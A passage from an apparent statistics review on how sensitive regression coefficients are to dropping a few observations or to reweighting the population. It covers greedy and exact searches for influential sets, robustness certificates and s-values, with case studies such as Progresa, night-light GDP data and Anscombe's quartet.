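| Small distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | fails | fails | works |
| Inputs that barely vary, plus a cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40, −1.04 | fails | fails | works |
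| Expression of two genes in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536, −0.003 | fails | fails | works |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78, −6.66 | fails | fails | works |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | −0.69, 0.40 | works | works | works |

In the first row, the outlier is a million units away in both directions. It pulls the line so close to itself that its residual nearly vanishes, and the other term in its influence score also shrinks, so the scores rank an ordinary case above it. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ fixes this for a single observation, but outliers in a cluster can still mask one another.

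Greedy search deals with masking by computing the exact effect of dropping each remaining observation, removing the one with the largest effect, refitting and repeating. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this for influential sets in 2021, following a suggestion in a 1980 textbook. In the two-case example, once the first distant case is gone, the second has an effect of 1.98 and is easy to find.

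Greedy search was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. On 75,000 simulated observations with 50 inputs it took 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores. They recommend it to anyone who can afford the time, together with plots of the data. That seems right, as the cases that defeated the faster methods had extreme leverage and would stand out in a plot. (They did thin the housing data so that three houses made up about 1 percent of it.)

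Greedy search can still fail badly when the set it must find is large. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, regressed house values in 506 Boston census tracts on the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots. Greedy search removed 90 percent of the tracts before the zoning coefficient reached zero, but removing a particular 27 percent was enough. Those were the only tracts with any land zoned for large lots, and all had low crime. They influenced the coefficient jointly, so the effect of removing any single tract did not reveal the set.

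Huang and colleagues found no realistic case where greedy search with exact effects failed when removing less than 1 percent of the data was enough to change the result. The method is therefore good for the small shifts people usually have in mind, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

### An exact search for one coefficient

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) presents a fast method that does have a guarantee, but it handles only one coefficient, after the analyst has regressed out the other inputs.

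To do this, regress the input of interest on all the other inputs and keep the residuals x̃ᵢ. Do the same for the outcome to get ỹᵢ. Regressing ỹ on x̃ gives the same coefficient, β̂, as the full regression. Let r̃ᵢ = ỹᵢ − β̂x̃ᵢ. With x̃ and ỹ held fixed, the deletion formula becomes a ratio of two ordinary numbers:

β̂ − β̂₋S = Σ_S x̃ᵢr̃ᵢ / Σ_K x̃ᵢ².

Let wᵢ = x̃ᵢr̃ᵢ and cᵢ = x̃ᵢ², and let T be the sum of all the cᵢ. Removing a set of observations can change the coefficient a lot because the set's wᵢ have a large sum, or because its cᵢ do, which leaves a small denominator (T minus the sum of the set's cᵢ). The search has to balance the two.

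The trick is to ask whether any set of size k can lower the coefficient by more than some amount η. Multiplying out the ratio, this requires

Σ_S(wᵢ + ηcᵢ) > ηT.

Each observation now contributes separately to the left-hand side, so the best set is just the k observations with the highest values of wᵢ + ηcᵢ. The algorithm, an application of a 1967 method by Werner Dinkelbach, uses this repeatedly:

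1. Start with η = 0.
2. Compute wᵢ + ηcᵢ for every observation and take the k highest.
3. Calculate the exact ratio for this set and make it the new η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

When the set stops changing, the highest possible total equals ηT, so no set of that size can do better. The algorithm must stop because η rises with every improvement and there are only finitely many sets. Its first round ranks observations exactly as the influence scores do, since ψᵢ = wᵢ/T. Later rounds also favor observations with high leverage.

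A made-up example has 15 observations, a fitted slope of 0.3 and k = 2. Observations A and B each have w = 10 and c = 100, C and D each have w = 12 and c = 4, and the other 11 each have w = −4 and c = 4, so T = 252.

| Round | η | Score of A and B | Score of C and D | Set chosen | Fall in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 | C, D | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 19.8 | 12.4 | A, B | 0.385 |
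| 3 | 0.385 | 48.5 | 13.5 | A, B | 0.385 |

Influence scores alone would have chosen C and D and left the slope at about 0.2. Dropping A and B makes it −0.085.

Konrad and Kuschnig tested the algorithm on more than 10,000 simulated datasets for each design, all small enough for a full search, and it always found the best set. With a million observations and sets of 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds. They also ran it on the seven microcredit trials and found that greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change, though often by removing different households. In the Mongolian trial, greedy search removed an observation early on that was not in the best larger sets. It never puts an observation back, so the gap kept growing.

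In a real refit, dropping cases also changes the regressions that produced x̃ and ỹ, even when the only other input is the constant. The algorithm doesn't account for this, so its answer is exact for the one-input problem but might not be the best set for the full regression. An analyst should therefore refit the full regression without the chosen set. If the coefficient changes sign, the full regression is not robust to dropping those cases. An unchanged sign doesn't prove it robust, because dropping a different set might still change the sign.

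### Proving that no small set exists

Every search described so far can show that a coefficient is fragile. Showing that the coefficient of a full regression is robust requires a proof that removing any set of observations below a certain size cannot reverse it. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on the number of removals needed, while any set whose removal reverses the coefficient gives an upper bound.

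*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives an efficient exact method for a common case, regressing an outcome on a single yes-or-no treatment. The coefficient is then the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. To lower it, one removes the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest. For k removals, there are at most k + 1 ways to divide them between the groups, so each can be checked. The microcredit regressions have this form. For more general regressions, Freund and Hopkins use optimisation software, which leaves wide gaps between the upper and lower bounds on some datasets.

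Moitra and Rohatgi let each observation's weight be any number between 0 and 1, and ask how much total weight must be removed to bring the coefficient to zero. If that coefficient is set to zero and all the others are fixed, the conditions for a least-squares fit become linear in the weights, and a linear program finds the weights that keep the most data. Trying many values of the other coefficients gives an upper bound on the weight that must be removed. A lower bound has to hold for every possible value of those coefficients, so the method divides the possible values into regions and computes a lower bound in each.

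In a Boston regression of house values on zoning, number of rooms and highway access, the researchers found that removing about 8 percent of the tracts (roughly 40) cancels the zoning coefficient. They also proved that cancelling it requires removing at least 22.4 tracts' worth of weight. Across all 156 ordered pairs of inputs, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two in 116 cases. Cancelling some coefficients required removing more than half the data. The computation grows so quickly with the number of inputs that they used only two or three at a time.

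*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents the first useful certificates for real regressions with four or more inputs. Its algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of removing observations into a first-order part, which depends only on the influence scores, and a remainder, which comes from the change in XᵀX. It then bounds the remainder for any set of a given size. The resulting bounds hold for every dataset, however the data arose, but they can be loose.

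The bounds are especially loose when the inputs include categories, such as a separate yes-or-no variable for each region. If a region has only 12 people, dropping all 12 leaves its coefficient undefined, and the general bound breaks down. A second algorithm, OHARE, avoids this by treating categories separately.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also built an example that shows why failing to find a small set of observations that flips a coefficient's sign is weak evidence that no such set exists. In their first dataset, the sign stays the same after the removal of any 158 observations. They then changed one input slightly, which made the sign extremely fragile, but neither influence scores nor greedy search detected this.

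The 14 published regressions tested with OHARE included the seven Oregon health measures, which took between 7 and 10 minutes each. For reporting good health or better, OHARE proved that reversing the sign requires removing at least 77 of the 23,361 people. The smallest set that the searches found to reverse it had 257 people, slightly fewer than in Broderick and colleagues' own analysis. The true minimum is therefore between 0.33 and 1.1 percent of the sample. For the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities, the certified minimum was 21 and the smallest set found had 72 people. Across all seven measures, the set found was between 3.3 and 3.8 times as large as the certified minimum.

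## When sensitivity to a few observations is a warning

When removing 257 of 23,361 people can flip a coefficient's sign, an analyst still has to judge how alarming that is. A search for the worst possible removal will always find one that moves the coefficient, so the analyst needs to know how far the worst removal would move it if nothing were wrong with the data.

### What well-behaved data can withstand

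Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, analyzed how removing observations affects least squares. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one population, and that the inputs and the outcome have light tails, so that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The inputs must also vary appreciably in every direction, which rules out nearly collinear inputs. The true relationship can be curved.

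Under these conditions, removing any k observations changes a given coefficient, with high probability, by at most

C · (k/n) · log(en/k),

where e ≈ 2.718 and C depends on the spread of the outcome, the tails of the inputs and how little the inputs vary in their weakest direction. If k/n shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so does the largest possible change. The k/n arises because each observation has a weight of about 1/n. The logarithm arises because the analyst removes the worst observations instead of typical ones. With light tails, the k largest influence scores exceed a typical score by a factor of roughly log(n/k), but with heavy tails the factor can be far larger.

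The theorem may seem to contradict the earlier result that dropping 1 percent of the data matters just as much in a huge sample. The difference is that Broderick and colleagues keep the share fixed, while Azar and colleagues let it shrink. Suppose a regression has one input, and both the input and the noise are standard normal. Dropping the worst 100 of 10,000 observations changes the slope by about 0.039. In a sample of a million, dropping the worst 100 changes it by only about 0.0008, but dropping the worst 1 percent still changes it by 0.039. (The figure of 0.027 in the previous section assumed normal influence scores. Here each score is a product of two normal variables, which has heavier tails.)

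Azar and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model with normal inputs, the worst-case removal of a fixed share of the observations changes a coefficient by at least a positive amount that does not shrink to zero as the sample size n grows. Broderick and colleagues had derived the same expression from a first-order approximation with one input. Azar and colleagues' proof covers the exact change and allows many inputs.

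It is harder to say how small k/n has to be in practice. Azar and colleagues give explicit constants for normal data, but these are very loose. In the example above, their bound for dropping 1 percent of a very large sample is more than 10, while the actual change is about 0.039. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how sensitivity grows with k, but not for setting a safe number of removals. The growth rate seems realistic. In a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Azar and colleagues removed up to 44 patients to change the coefficient on body mass index, and the change followed the formula's curve after they chose the constant by eye.

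Estimates can also be stable under removal without being accurate. When the number of inputs is comparable to n, removing a few observations still changes the estimates little, but they do not converge to β(P) as the sample grows.

Azar and colleagues conclude that if a handful of observations changes the coefficients a lot, the analyst should suspect nearly collinear inputs, heavy tails, or observations that are not independent draws from one population. The analyst should also suspect a small effect. The theorem limits how far a coefficient can move, but a coefficient near zero can change sign without moving far. A small effect probably explains the fragile Oregon Medicaid results for yes-or-no health measures, since those measures can't have heavy tails.

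### Extreme outcomes in the cash-transfer data

Mexico's Progresa programme gave cash to poor households in 320 villages, chosen at random from 506. Angelucci and De Giorgi (2009) estimated its effect on the consumption of both poor households and their non-poor neighbours, who received no cash. Earlier audits had found some of these estimates very fragile.

Azar and colleagues re-examined them with Huber regression, which replaces the squared residual z² with a loss that grows more slowly for large residuals:

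- z²/2 if |z| ≤ τ
- τ(|z| − τ/2) if |z| > τ

The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds τ in absolute value. At the minimum, Σxᵢ·clip(rᵢ) = 0, where clip(rᵢ) is the residual limited to the range from −τ to τ. A household with an enormous outcome therefore influences the fitted line no more than one with the same inputs and a residual of exactly τ. Huber regression does not limit the influence of extreme inputs, because xᵢ is not clipped.

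The table gives each estimated effect in pesos and the number of households whose removal reverses its sign. Greedy search found these sets of households, and the certified minimums for least squares come from Rubinstein and Hopkins.

| Households | Period | Sample | Least-squares effect | Certified minimum | Set found | Huber effect | Set found with Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 10,781 | 16.5 | 119 | 224 | 14.2 | 570 |
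| Poor | 9 | 9,489 | 28.7 | 126 | 314 | 22.1 | 817 |
| Poor | 10 | 10,368 | 32.5 | 178 | 555 | 26.0 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor | 8 | 4,543 | −5.5 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Non-poor | 9 | 3,769 | 23.2 | 17 | 21 | 11.2 | 124 |
| Non-poor | 10 | 4,191 | 21.1 | 20 | 26 | 13.4 | 162 |

In five of the six regressions, reversing the sign of the estimate requires removing roughly two to six times as many observations with Huber regression as with least squares. The exception is the non-poor in period 8, where the original estimate was not statistically significant.

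The removed poor households consumed on average about 2 to 3 standard deviations more than the mean, which is unsurprising because any search for influential observations will pick large residuals. The removed non-poor households averaged 7 to 10 standard deviations above the mean, so heavy tails are a convincing explanation for the fragile non-poor results. Heavy tails matter less for the poor, where reversing the sign requires removing 2 to 5 percent of the sample even with least squares.

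Azar and colleagues say that the Huber estimates closely match the original ones and seem to reaffirm the study. This is fair for the poor, but for the non-poor in periods 9 and 10, the Huber effects are only 48 and 64 percent of the least-squares effects. The Huber estimator makes the positive sign harder to overturn, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the analyst treats a few high-consuming households. Measuring how the programme changed a village's total consumption requires the average including those households, which the Huber coefficient may not estimate.

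The removal counts for the Huber fits are also upper limits. Azar and colleagues note that their comparison assumes greedy search is reasonably accurate, and they report no certified minimums for these fits.

### Why trimming did not help

Broderick and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same study, which is that trimming outliers does not necessarily make a result robust to dropping data. Angelucci and De Giorgi had already removed non-poor households with consumption above 10,000. Even so, in periods 9 and 10, dropping just three of the remaining households was enough to make each non-poor estimate statistically insignificant.

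The numbers from Azar and colleagues help explain why. The cut-off of 10,000 was more than 35 standard deviations above the mean, so trimming left most of the heavy tail in place. The highest-consuming household in the removed set consumed 5,801 in period 9 and 7,470 in period 10, well below the cut-off. Trimming deleted a few rows and kept the squared loss for the rest, while Huber regression kept every row and reduced the pull of all large residuals. The findings are compatible because the problem came largely from extreme outcomes, and this trimming rule was too mild to fix it.

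Broderick and colleagues' broader point, that a small effect can be fragile even without outliers, doesn't depend on this example. They also tested a Bayesian model of the seven microcredit trials, which has separate components for zero profits and for the long positive and negative tails. Although it modelled the tails realistically, its results were still sensitive to a small number of households. The model estimated microcredit's average effect on the positive tail at 0.078, with a standard error of 0.033. Dropping 74 of about 35,000 households (0.21 percent) changed the estimate's sign, and dropping 9 made it insignificant.

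Huber regression offers no general protection either. In Azar and colleagues' simulations with light-tailed data, its sensitivity grew with the number of observations removed, just as it did for least squares.

### Clustered observations in the night-lights data

Martinez (2022) studied whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth by comparing official GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He regressed the logarithm of GDP on the logarithm of light, an index of political freedom, the square of that index, and the product of log light and the index, with separate intercepts for each country and year. The coefficient on the product was about 0.021, which corresponds to autocracies overstating their growth by 35 percent. Heavy tails are probably not the main reason this estimate is sensitive to a few observations.

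Removing 110 of the 3,895 country-years reverses the coefficient's sign, and Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that at least 29 removals are necessary. With Huber regression, Azar and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.018 and needed 170 removals to reverse its sign. In both cases, the removed observations came disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years.

Azar and colleagues attribute the fragility to this correlation, because their theorem requires independent observations. The correlation may not be the whole explanation, since to first order the worst removal depends on how large the top influence scores are, not on whether they belong to the same country. But clustering affects how plausible the removal is, because when a government revises its accounts, many of its years change together. The 110 removed observations are equivalent to the full records of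 five countries, so a few events could have the same effect as 110 unrelated ones.

With least squares, eight countries lost at least five years each, and three of them were classed as not free. With Huber regression, thirteen countries lost that much, including eight classed as not free. The difference may be because a few autocracies exaggerate a lot, but Azar and colleagues leave the question open.

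### Testing whether influence is excessive

Comparing a set's influence with what random sampling would produce requires the distribution of the maximum influence, not of a typical observation's influence. Konrad and Kuschnig derive this distribution in *Testing Most Influential Sets*. As the sample grows, it approaches one of two standard forms:

- The Gumbel distribution applies if the inputs and residuals have light tails, or if the set grows with the sample while remaining a vanishing share of it. The probability of a maximum above δ is 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)), where a is the location and b the scale. It falls off exponentially.
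- The Fréchet distribution applies if the set has a fixed size and the inputs or residuals have heavy tails. The probability falls off only as a power of δ, so enormous influence can arise by chance.

The test has three steps:

1. Estimate how heavy the tails of the inputs and residuals are, and choose the distribution accordingly.
2. Set the suspicious observations aside, split the rest into M blocks, find the maximum influence in each block, and fit a and b to these maximums. For the Gumbel distribution, add b·log M to a, because the largest of M such maximums has the same distribution shifted by that amount.
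3. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one. A low probability means that the influence is excessive.

They applied the test to a disputed finding about terrain. Rugged land generally goes with lower incomes, but Nunn and Puga (2012) found that it seems to benefit African economies compared with the rest of the world. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma later showed that this difference is no longer statistically significant after dropping the Seychelles and any one of four other small countries from the data.

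Removing the Seychelles alone changes the coefficient by 0.077, while the fitted location for a single country is 0.020, and the p-value is below 0.001. The Seychelles paired with Rwanda, Eswatini or the Comoros also have excessive influence, with p-values of 0.004 or less. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho together changes the coefficient by 0.046. The fitted location a is 0.036 and the scale b is 0.007, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. This pair changes the coefficient less than the Seychelles do alone, so Lesotho seems to offset part of their influence, and the higher p-value doesn't mean that the Seychelles' own influence is normal.

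Konrad and Kuschnig consider the controversy resolved and suspect that country size confounds the original finding. The test supports the view that the Seychelles are unusual, but it can't show why.

Results on datasets used to study fairness show that excessive influence is different from a reversed conclusion. In a law-school dataset of 20,800 people, the coefficient for the race category "Other" is −0.041. Removing 77 people changes it to +0.112, which is statistically significant, but the test finds this influence within the expected range. Removing a different set of 17 people changes it only to −0.022, yet that influence is excessive (p = 0.019). The "Other" category has only 378 people, so 77 removals are equivalent to 20 percent of that group, although they are only 0.4 percent of the whole sample.

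In a census dataset on income, removing 1 percent of the 32,561 people could raise the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and neither change was excessive. In a dataset on crime in 1,994 communities, removing two communities raised the coefficient on the Black share of the population by more than 22 percent, which was excessive. Removing two more then lowered it by over 10 percent, which was also excessive. The combined change from removing all four was not excessive because the two effects largely cancelled.

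A set of observations can pass the test and still determine the explanation. When the data have heavy tails, the test allows for very large influence, so one household could determine a coefficient's sign without its influence counting as excessive. The theory also assumes that residuals are independent of the inputs, which fails when a straight line approximates a curve. Konrad and Kuschnig describe the test as deliberately conservative, so it will miss some real problems.

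### Reading a fragile result

It is best to start by examining the removed observations. In their work on exact search, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend plotting the largest possible change in each direction as more observations are removed. A large early jump suggests that influence is concentrated in a few observations, while a gradual rise suggests that it is spread across many. Different sets can have nearly the same effect, so the features that the removed observations share are more informative than the exact list.

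Sometimes a data error makes a result sensitive to a few observations. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, the slope relating head length to leg-bone length is 0.011, with a standard error of 0.030. Removing one bird raises the slope to 0.219, with a standard error of 0.029. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered that bird's two measurements in the wrong columns, since swapping them gives ordinary values. Correcting or excluding such a record is reasonable. Not every visible error matters, though. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 921 cash-transfer records with missing or odd entries, such as a "9.0" for sex, and the estimates barely changed.

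If the values are genuine but extreme, the analyst has to decide whether the explanation should describe the average or the typical case. Inputs can be extreme as well as outcomes. In the cash-transfer data, about 50 of more than 10,000 households accounted for over 80 percent of the variance in land ownership. Rubinstein and Hopkins switched to a logarithmic scale and could then certify robustness to many more removals. Konrad and Kuschnig advise against trimming extreme values or capping them to match the rest of the data, because this can hide real relationships. A similar objection applies to Huber regression, because its solution is the same as a least-squares fit to outcomes whose large residuals have been capped at τ. Reporting both the Huber fit and the ordinary least-squares fit lets readers see how much the explanation depends on the choice.

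When the removed rows share a country, a village or a year, it makes sense to repeat the analysis, removing whole clusters instead of single rows. A target population may gain or lose a whole cluster, so the number of clusters that must be removed to change the conclusion is more relevant than the number of rows.

The removed cases may also belong to a real subgroup where the relationship differs. If so, deleting them would hide the most useful finding. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend analysing an excessively influential set separately and reporting results with and without it. Anyone applying the explanation elsewhere then mainly needs to know the subgroup's share of the target population.

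If the observations are accurate, unremarkable and scattered, the effect is probably small compared with the variation between cases. Cleaning the data won't help, and neither will a larger sample of the same kind. Broderick and colleagues say the investigator then has to ask a different question or find different data. They advise treating such results as less applicable to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, though they don't recommend discarding them.

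## Measuring the smallest shift that reverses a coefficient

Deleting observations changes a distribution abruptly, because each case either keeps its weight or loses all of it. Real populations often differ more gently, with some kinds of people a little more common and others a little less. Finding the smallest such change that brings a coefficient to zero requires a way to measure the size of a change.

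### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the s-value

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence starts from the importance weight q(z)/p(z), which is how much more likely a case z is under the target Q than under the source P. It averages the logarithm of this weight over Q:

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(q(Z)/p(Z))].

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q contains cases that P never produces. Suppose half of a lender's source applicants live in cities. If the target population differs only in that share, the divergence is 0.02 when the share is 60 percent and 0.37 when it is 90 percent.

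Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, turn this into a measure of fragility. For a parameter θ, such as an average or a regression coefficient,

s(θ, P) = the largest exp(−D(Q‖P)) among distributions Q with θ(Q) = 0.

A value near 1 means a tiny shift can bring the parameter to zero, while a value of 0 means no reweighting of the source can. The analyst doesn't have to choose the size of the shift beforehand, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) counts as an advantage over methods that guard against shifts up to a fixed size.

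The effect of deleting cases can be measured on the same scale. Dropping a share α of the cases makes the remaining ones 1/(1−α) times as common, so exp(−D) is exactly 1−α. Removing 0.67 percent of the people changed the sign of one of the Oregon health results, so its s-value is at least 0.993.

### Exponential tilting

A search over all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but for an average it reduces to a search over one number. If Z has a positive average under P and can take values on both sides of zero, then

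s = the smallest value of E_P[e^(λZ)] over all numbers λ.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler take this result from Donsker and Varadhan (1976). At the best λ, the derivative E_P[Z·e^(λZ)] is zero, so Z averages zero when each case gets the weight e^(λZ)/s. Statisticians call this weighting exponential tilting. The logarithm of the weight is λZ − ln s, which averages −ln s under any Q that gives Z an average of zero. For the tilted distribution, this average is its divergence from P. Any other such Q has a larger divergence from P, and the difference equals the divergence of Q from the tilted distribution.

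Suppose a new fee saves 75 percent of borrowers one dollar and costs the other 25 percent one dollar. The s-value is the minimum of 0.75e^λ + 0.25e^(−λ) over λ, which is 0.87. The corresponding tilt makes savers two-thirds as common and losers twice as common, so each group is half the population. If every borrower saved at least one cent, s would be 0, because no reweighting of the borrowers could bring the average saving down to zero.

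If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then s = exp(−μ²/(2σ²)). A mean of 0.1 standard deviations gives s = 0.995. A larger sample doesn't make the finding more stable, which is also true when stability is measured by dropping a fixed share of the data.

### From averages to regression coefficients

A regression coefficient is defined by a condition on averages, though it is not itself an average. The coefficients under Q equal a list η exactly when E_Q[X(Y − Xᵀη)] = 0. To find the smallest shift that produces a complete list η, an analyst can therefore tilt as before, with one λ for each coefficient. The problem stays convex, so a standard algorithm will solve it.

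Usually the question is about one coefficient. The analyst sets it to zero and lets the intercept and the other coefficients be whatever makes the shift smallest:

s = max over the other coefficients of [min over λ of E_P[exp(λᵀX(Y − Xᵀη))]].

The outer maximization is nonconvex and can have several local peaks. For example, suppose 20 percent of people receive a treatment, outcomes in both groups are normal with standard deviation 1, and the treatment raises the average by 3. A search that starts with the intercept near the untreated average reaches a peak of 0.80. A search that starts near the treated average can stop at 0.21, which makes the effect look much more stable than it is.

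The better solution leaves the untreated people almost unchanged and shrinks the treated group from 20 percent of the population to 0.3 percent, keeping mostly those who did badly. More generally, consider a regression on one yes-or-no input, where a group makes up a share p of the source and has some members with outcomes above the other group's average and some below. The s-value is then at least 1−p however large the effect, so coefficients for rare groups look fragile by this measure.

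Any shift that a search finds does reverse the coefficient, so a high s-value proves fragility, but a low one might only mean that the search missed a smaller shift. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also offer a quick check that keeps the other coefficients at their fitted values. It gives a lower bound on s, so it too can prove fragility but not stability.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, use a shortcut based on influence scores. To first order, the coefficient under Q is the fitted coefficient plus the average over Q of the scores, each multiplied by the sample size n. This is an average, so simple tilting applies. When the coefficient is small compared with the spread of those scores, the result is roughly

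s ≈ exp(−t²/2n),

where t is the t-statistic based on the sandwich standard error. For the Oregon result, with t of about 5.8 and roughly 23,000 people, s is about 0.999. That is higher than the 0.993 from deletion because a tilt spreads small changes over everyone.

### The normal case

When an input and an outcome are jointly normal, the answer has a simple form. Scale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation, so that R² = ρ². With the intercept at zero, which is the best choice here, the tilting formula gives

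E_P[e^(λXY)] = [1 − 2ρλ − (1−ρ²)λ²]^(−1/2).

This is smallest at λ = −ρ/(1−ρ²), where it equals √(1−ρ²). Hence

D = −½ ln(1−R²) and s = √(1−R²).

With R² = 0.1, the divergence is 0.053 and s is 0.95. If ρ is positive, a person two standard deviations above average on both variables becomes about a quarter as common, while someone two above on the input and two below on the outcome becomes 4.3 times as common. If the regression has other inputs, the formula still holds with the partial R² in place of R². The partial R² is the share of the variance unexplained by the other inputs that this input explains.

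Almost all of this shift is in the conditional distribution of the outcome given the inputs. The change in the distribution of the inputs accounts for only 0.003 of the total divergence of 0.053.

### Shifting one variable at a time

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann point out that no finding holds under arbitrary shifts, so it helps to ask which kinds of shift would overturn it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's directional s-value, s_E, allows the distribution of one variable or group of variables E to change while the distribution of all other variables given E stays fixed. When the quantity of interest is an average, the analyst replaces Z in the tilting formula with its average at each value of E.

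If E contains all the inputs, this is covariate shift, which cannot change the fitted line when the true relationship is linear. The directional s-value in the normal case is therefore 0 for any non-zero slope. For the parabola y = x² with 55 percent of cases on the positive side, shifting to an even split makes the slope zero with a divergence of only 0.005, so the directional s-value is at least 0.995.

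A coefficient with a directional value of 0 can still change in size when the distribution shifts. In the credit example where the risk score is u², the score rises with u everywhere, so no mix of applicants can give a slope of zero and the value is 0, but the slope still went from 1 to 1.5. An analyst who cares about size can instead look for the smallest shift that moves the coefficient to some other value. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025), which applies the same idea to economic models, suggests a fall of 5 percent as one possible threshold. For a small coefficient, a fall of that size takes about 1/400 of the divergence needed to reach zero.

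### Anscombe's quartet

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four sets of 11 points that have almost the same regression line but look completely different in a plot. Gupta and Rothenhäusler report these values for the slopes:

| Set | Shape | Slope | p-value | s | Directional s (shift in x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noisy line | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | Smooth curve | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
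| 3 | Exact line with one outlier | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8, one at x = 19 | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |

In set 2, y rises with x and then falls, so dropping the four points with the lowest x leaves a slope of −0.007. That keeps 7/11 of the data, or 0.64, which is close to the reported value. The curve has almost no noise, so only the distribution of x can shift, and the two s-values agree. In set 1, the slope can reach zero only if the way y depends on x changes.

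The 0 for set 3 appears to be wrong. The outlier in that set is at x = 13, and the point at x = 14 is much lower. Putting 45 percent of the weight on x = 14, 34 percent on the outlier, 17 percent on x = 12 and 4 percent on x = 11 makes the slope slightly negative. For those weights exp(−D) is 0.29, so the overall s-value must be at least 0.28. The reported figure may come from a search that got stuck or from the quick lower bound.

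The 0 for set 4 is correct, even though one observation determines the slope. The ten points at x = 8 have outcomes between 5.25 and 8.84, and the point at x = 19 has an outcome of 12.50. Whatever weights the analyst chooses, the line passes through 12.50 at x = 19 and through some average of the other ten outcomes at x = 8, so its slope stays between 0.33 and 0.66. Giving the point at x = 19 less weight doesn't change this range, because the line still passes through it. Deleting the point removes all variation in x, so the slope is undefined.

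The s-value is computed as if that lone point fully described outcomes at x = 19. If the point is a recording error, or if other cases at x = 19 would have much lower outcomes, the slope could be very different. An s-value of 0 can mean either that the relationship is stable or that the source has too little data to reveal instability. An analyst needs leverage and deletion checks to tell which.

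### Is 0.6 a sensible threshold?

Gupta and Rothenhäusler say that any threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. For those who want a fixed number, they draw on experience to recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability.

In the normal formula, s is above 0.6 whenever R² is below 0.64, which means a correlation below 0.8. Few single inputs in social science or medicine reach 0.8. With R² = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the t-statistic is about 33, yet s is 0.95. A cutoff of 0.6 seems far too strict for overall s-values, because it would flag nearly every coefficient and wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to worry about.

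The threshold makes more sense for directional values. Moving the mean of a normal variable by m standard deviations has a divergence of m²/2, so a value of 0.6 corresponds to a move of about one standard deviation in a single variable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in the published version of *The s-value* (2023), drop the 0.6 recommendation and call coefficients unstable when a directional value exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to a move of 0.57 standard deviations. Even so, no fixed number can suit every dataset, because divergences add up across independent variables. Ten inputs that each move by 0.32 standard deviations have the same total divergence as one that moves by a full standard deviation. (Measured shifts between real populations give a better yardstick, and the next section covers them.)

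Someone who can name a plausible maximum divergence δ can report a range instead of a threshold. For the average of a normal variable with standard deviation 1, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann widen the usual 95 percent interval from ±1.96/√n to ±(1.96/√n + √(2δ)). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, sampling error contributes 0.02 to the half-width and the possible shift contributes 0.14. This range still assumes the worst case, and a population is unlikely to change in exactly the direction that moves the estimate most, so they also propose treating shifts as random.

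### A job-training programme

Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied directional s-values to an American employment programme that ran a randomised trial with 722 people in 1976 and 1977. They estimated that it raised earnings in 1978 by 820 dollars on average, with a standard error of 492. Shifting one characteristic at a time gave these values:

| Characteristic | Directional s-value |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 |
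| Earnings in 1975 | 0.96 |
| Education | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.52 |
| Married | 0 |
| No school degree | 0 |

The 0 for marriage means the estimated effect was positive for both married and unmarried people, so no mix of the two could cancel it. The 0.97 for age corresponds to moving a normal variable by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

The estimated effect changes sign within the data. It was 1,637 dollars (standard error 669) in a subset of 445 people that earlier researchers had extracted, and −848 dollars (standard error 657) among the other 277. The two groups differed significantly on several characteristics, so the warning looks justified. The directional values are probably somewhat too high, though, because they depend on estimates of how the effect varies with age or earnings, and noise in those estimates looks like real variation.

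A description of the shifted population can be easier to judge than an s-value. Egami's software package *exr*, which computes a related measure, provides such a description. In its example from the same programme, with a different outcome variable, the effect disappears in a population with an average age of 23.0 instead of 24.5, an average of 9.8 years of schooling instead of 10.3, and 84 percent without a degree instead of 78 percent. Someone who knows the next site can say whether its applicants might be similar.

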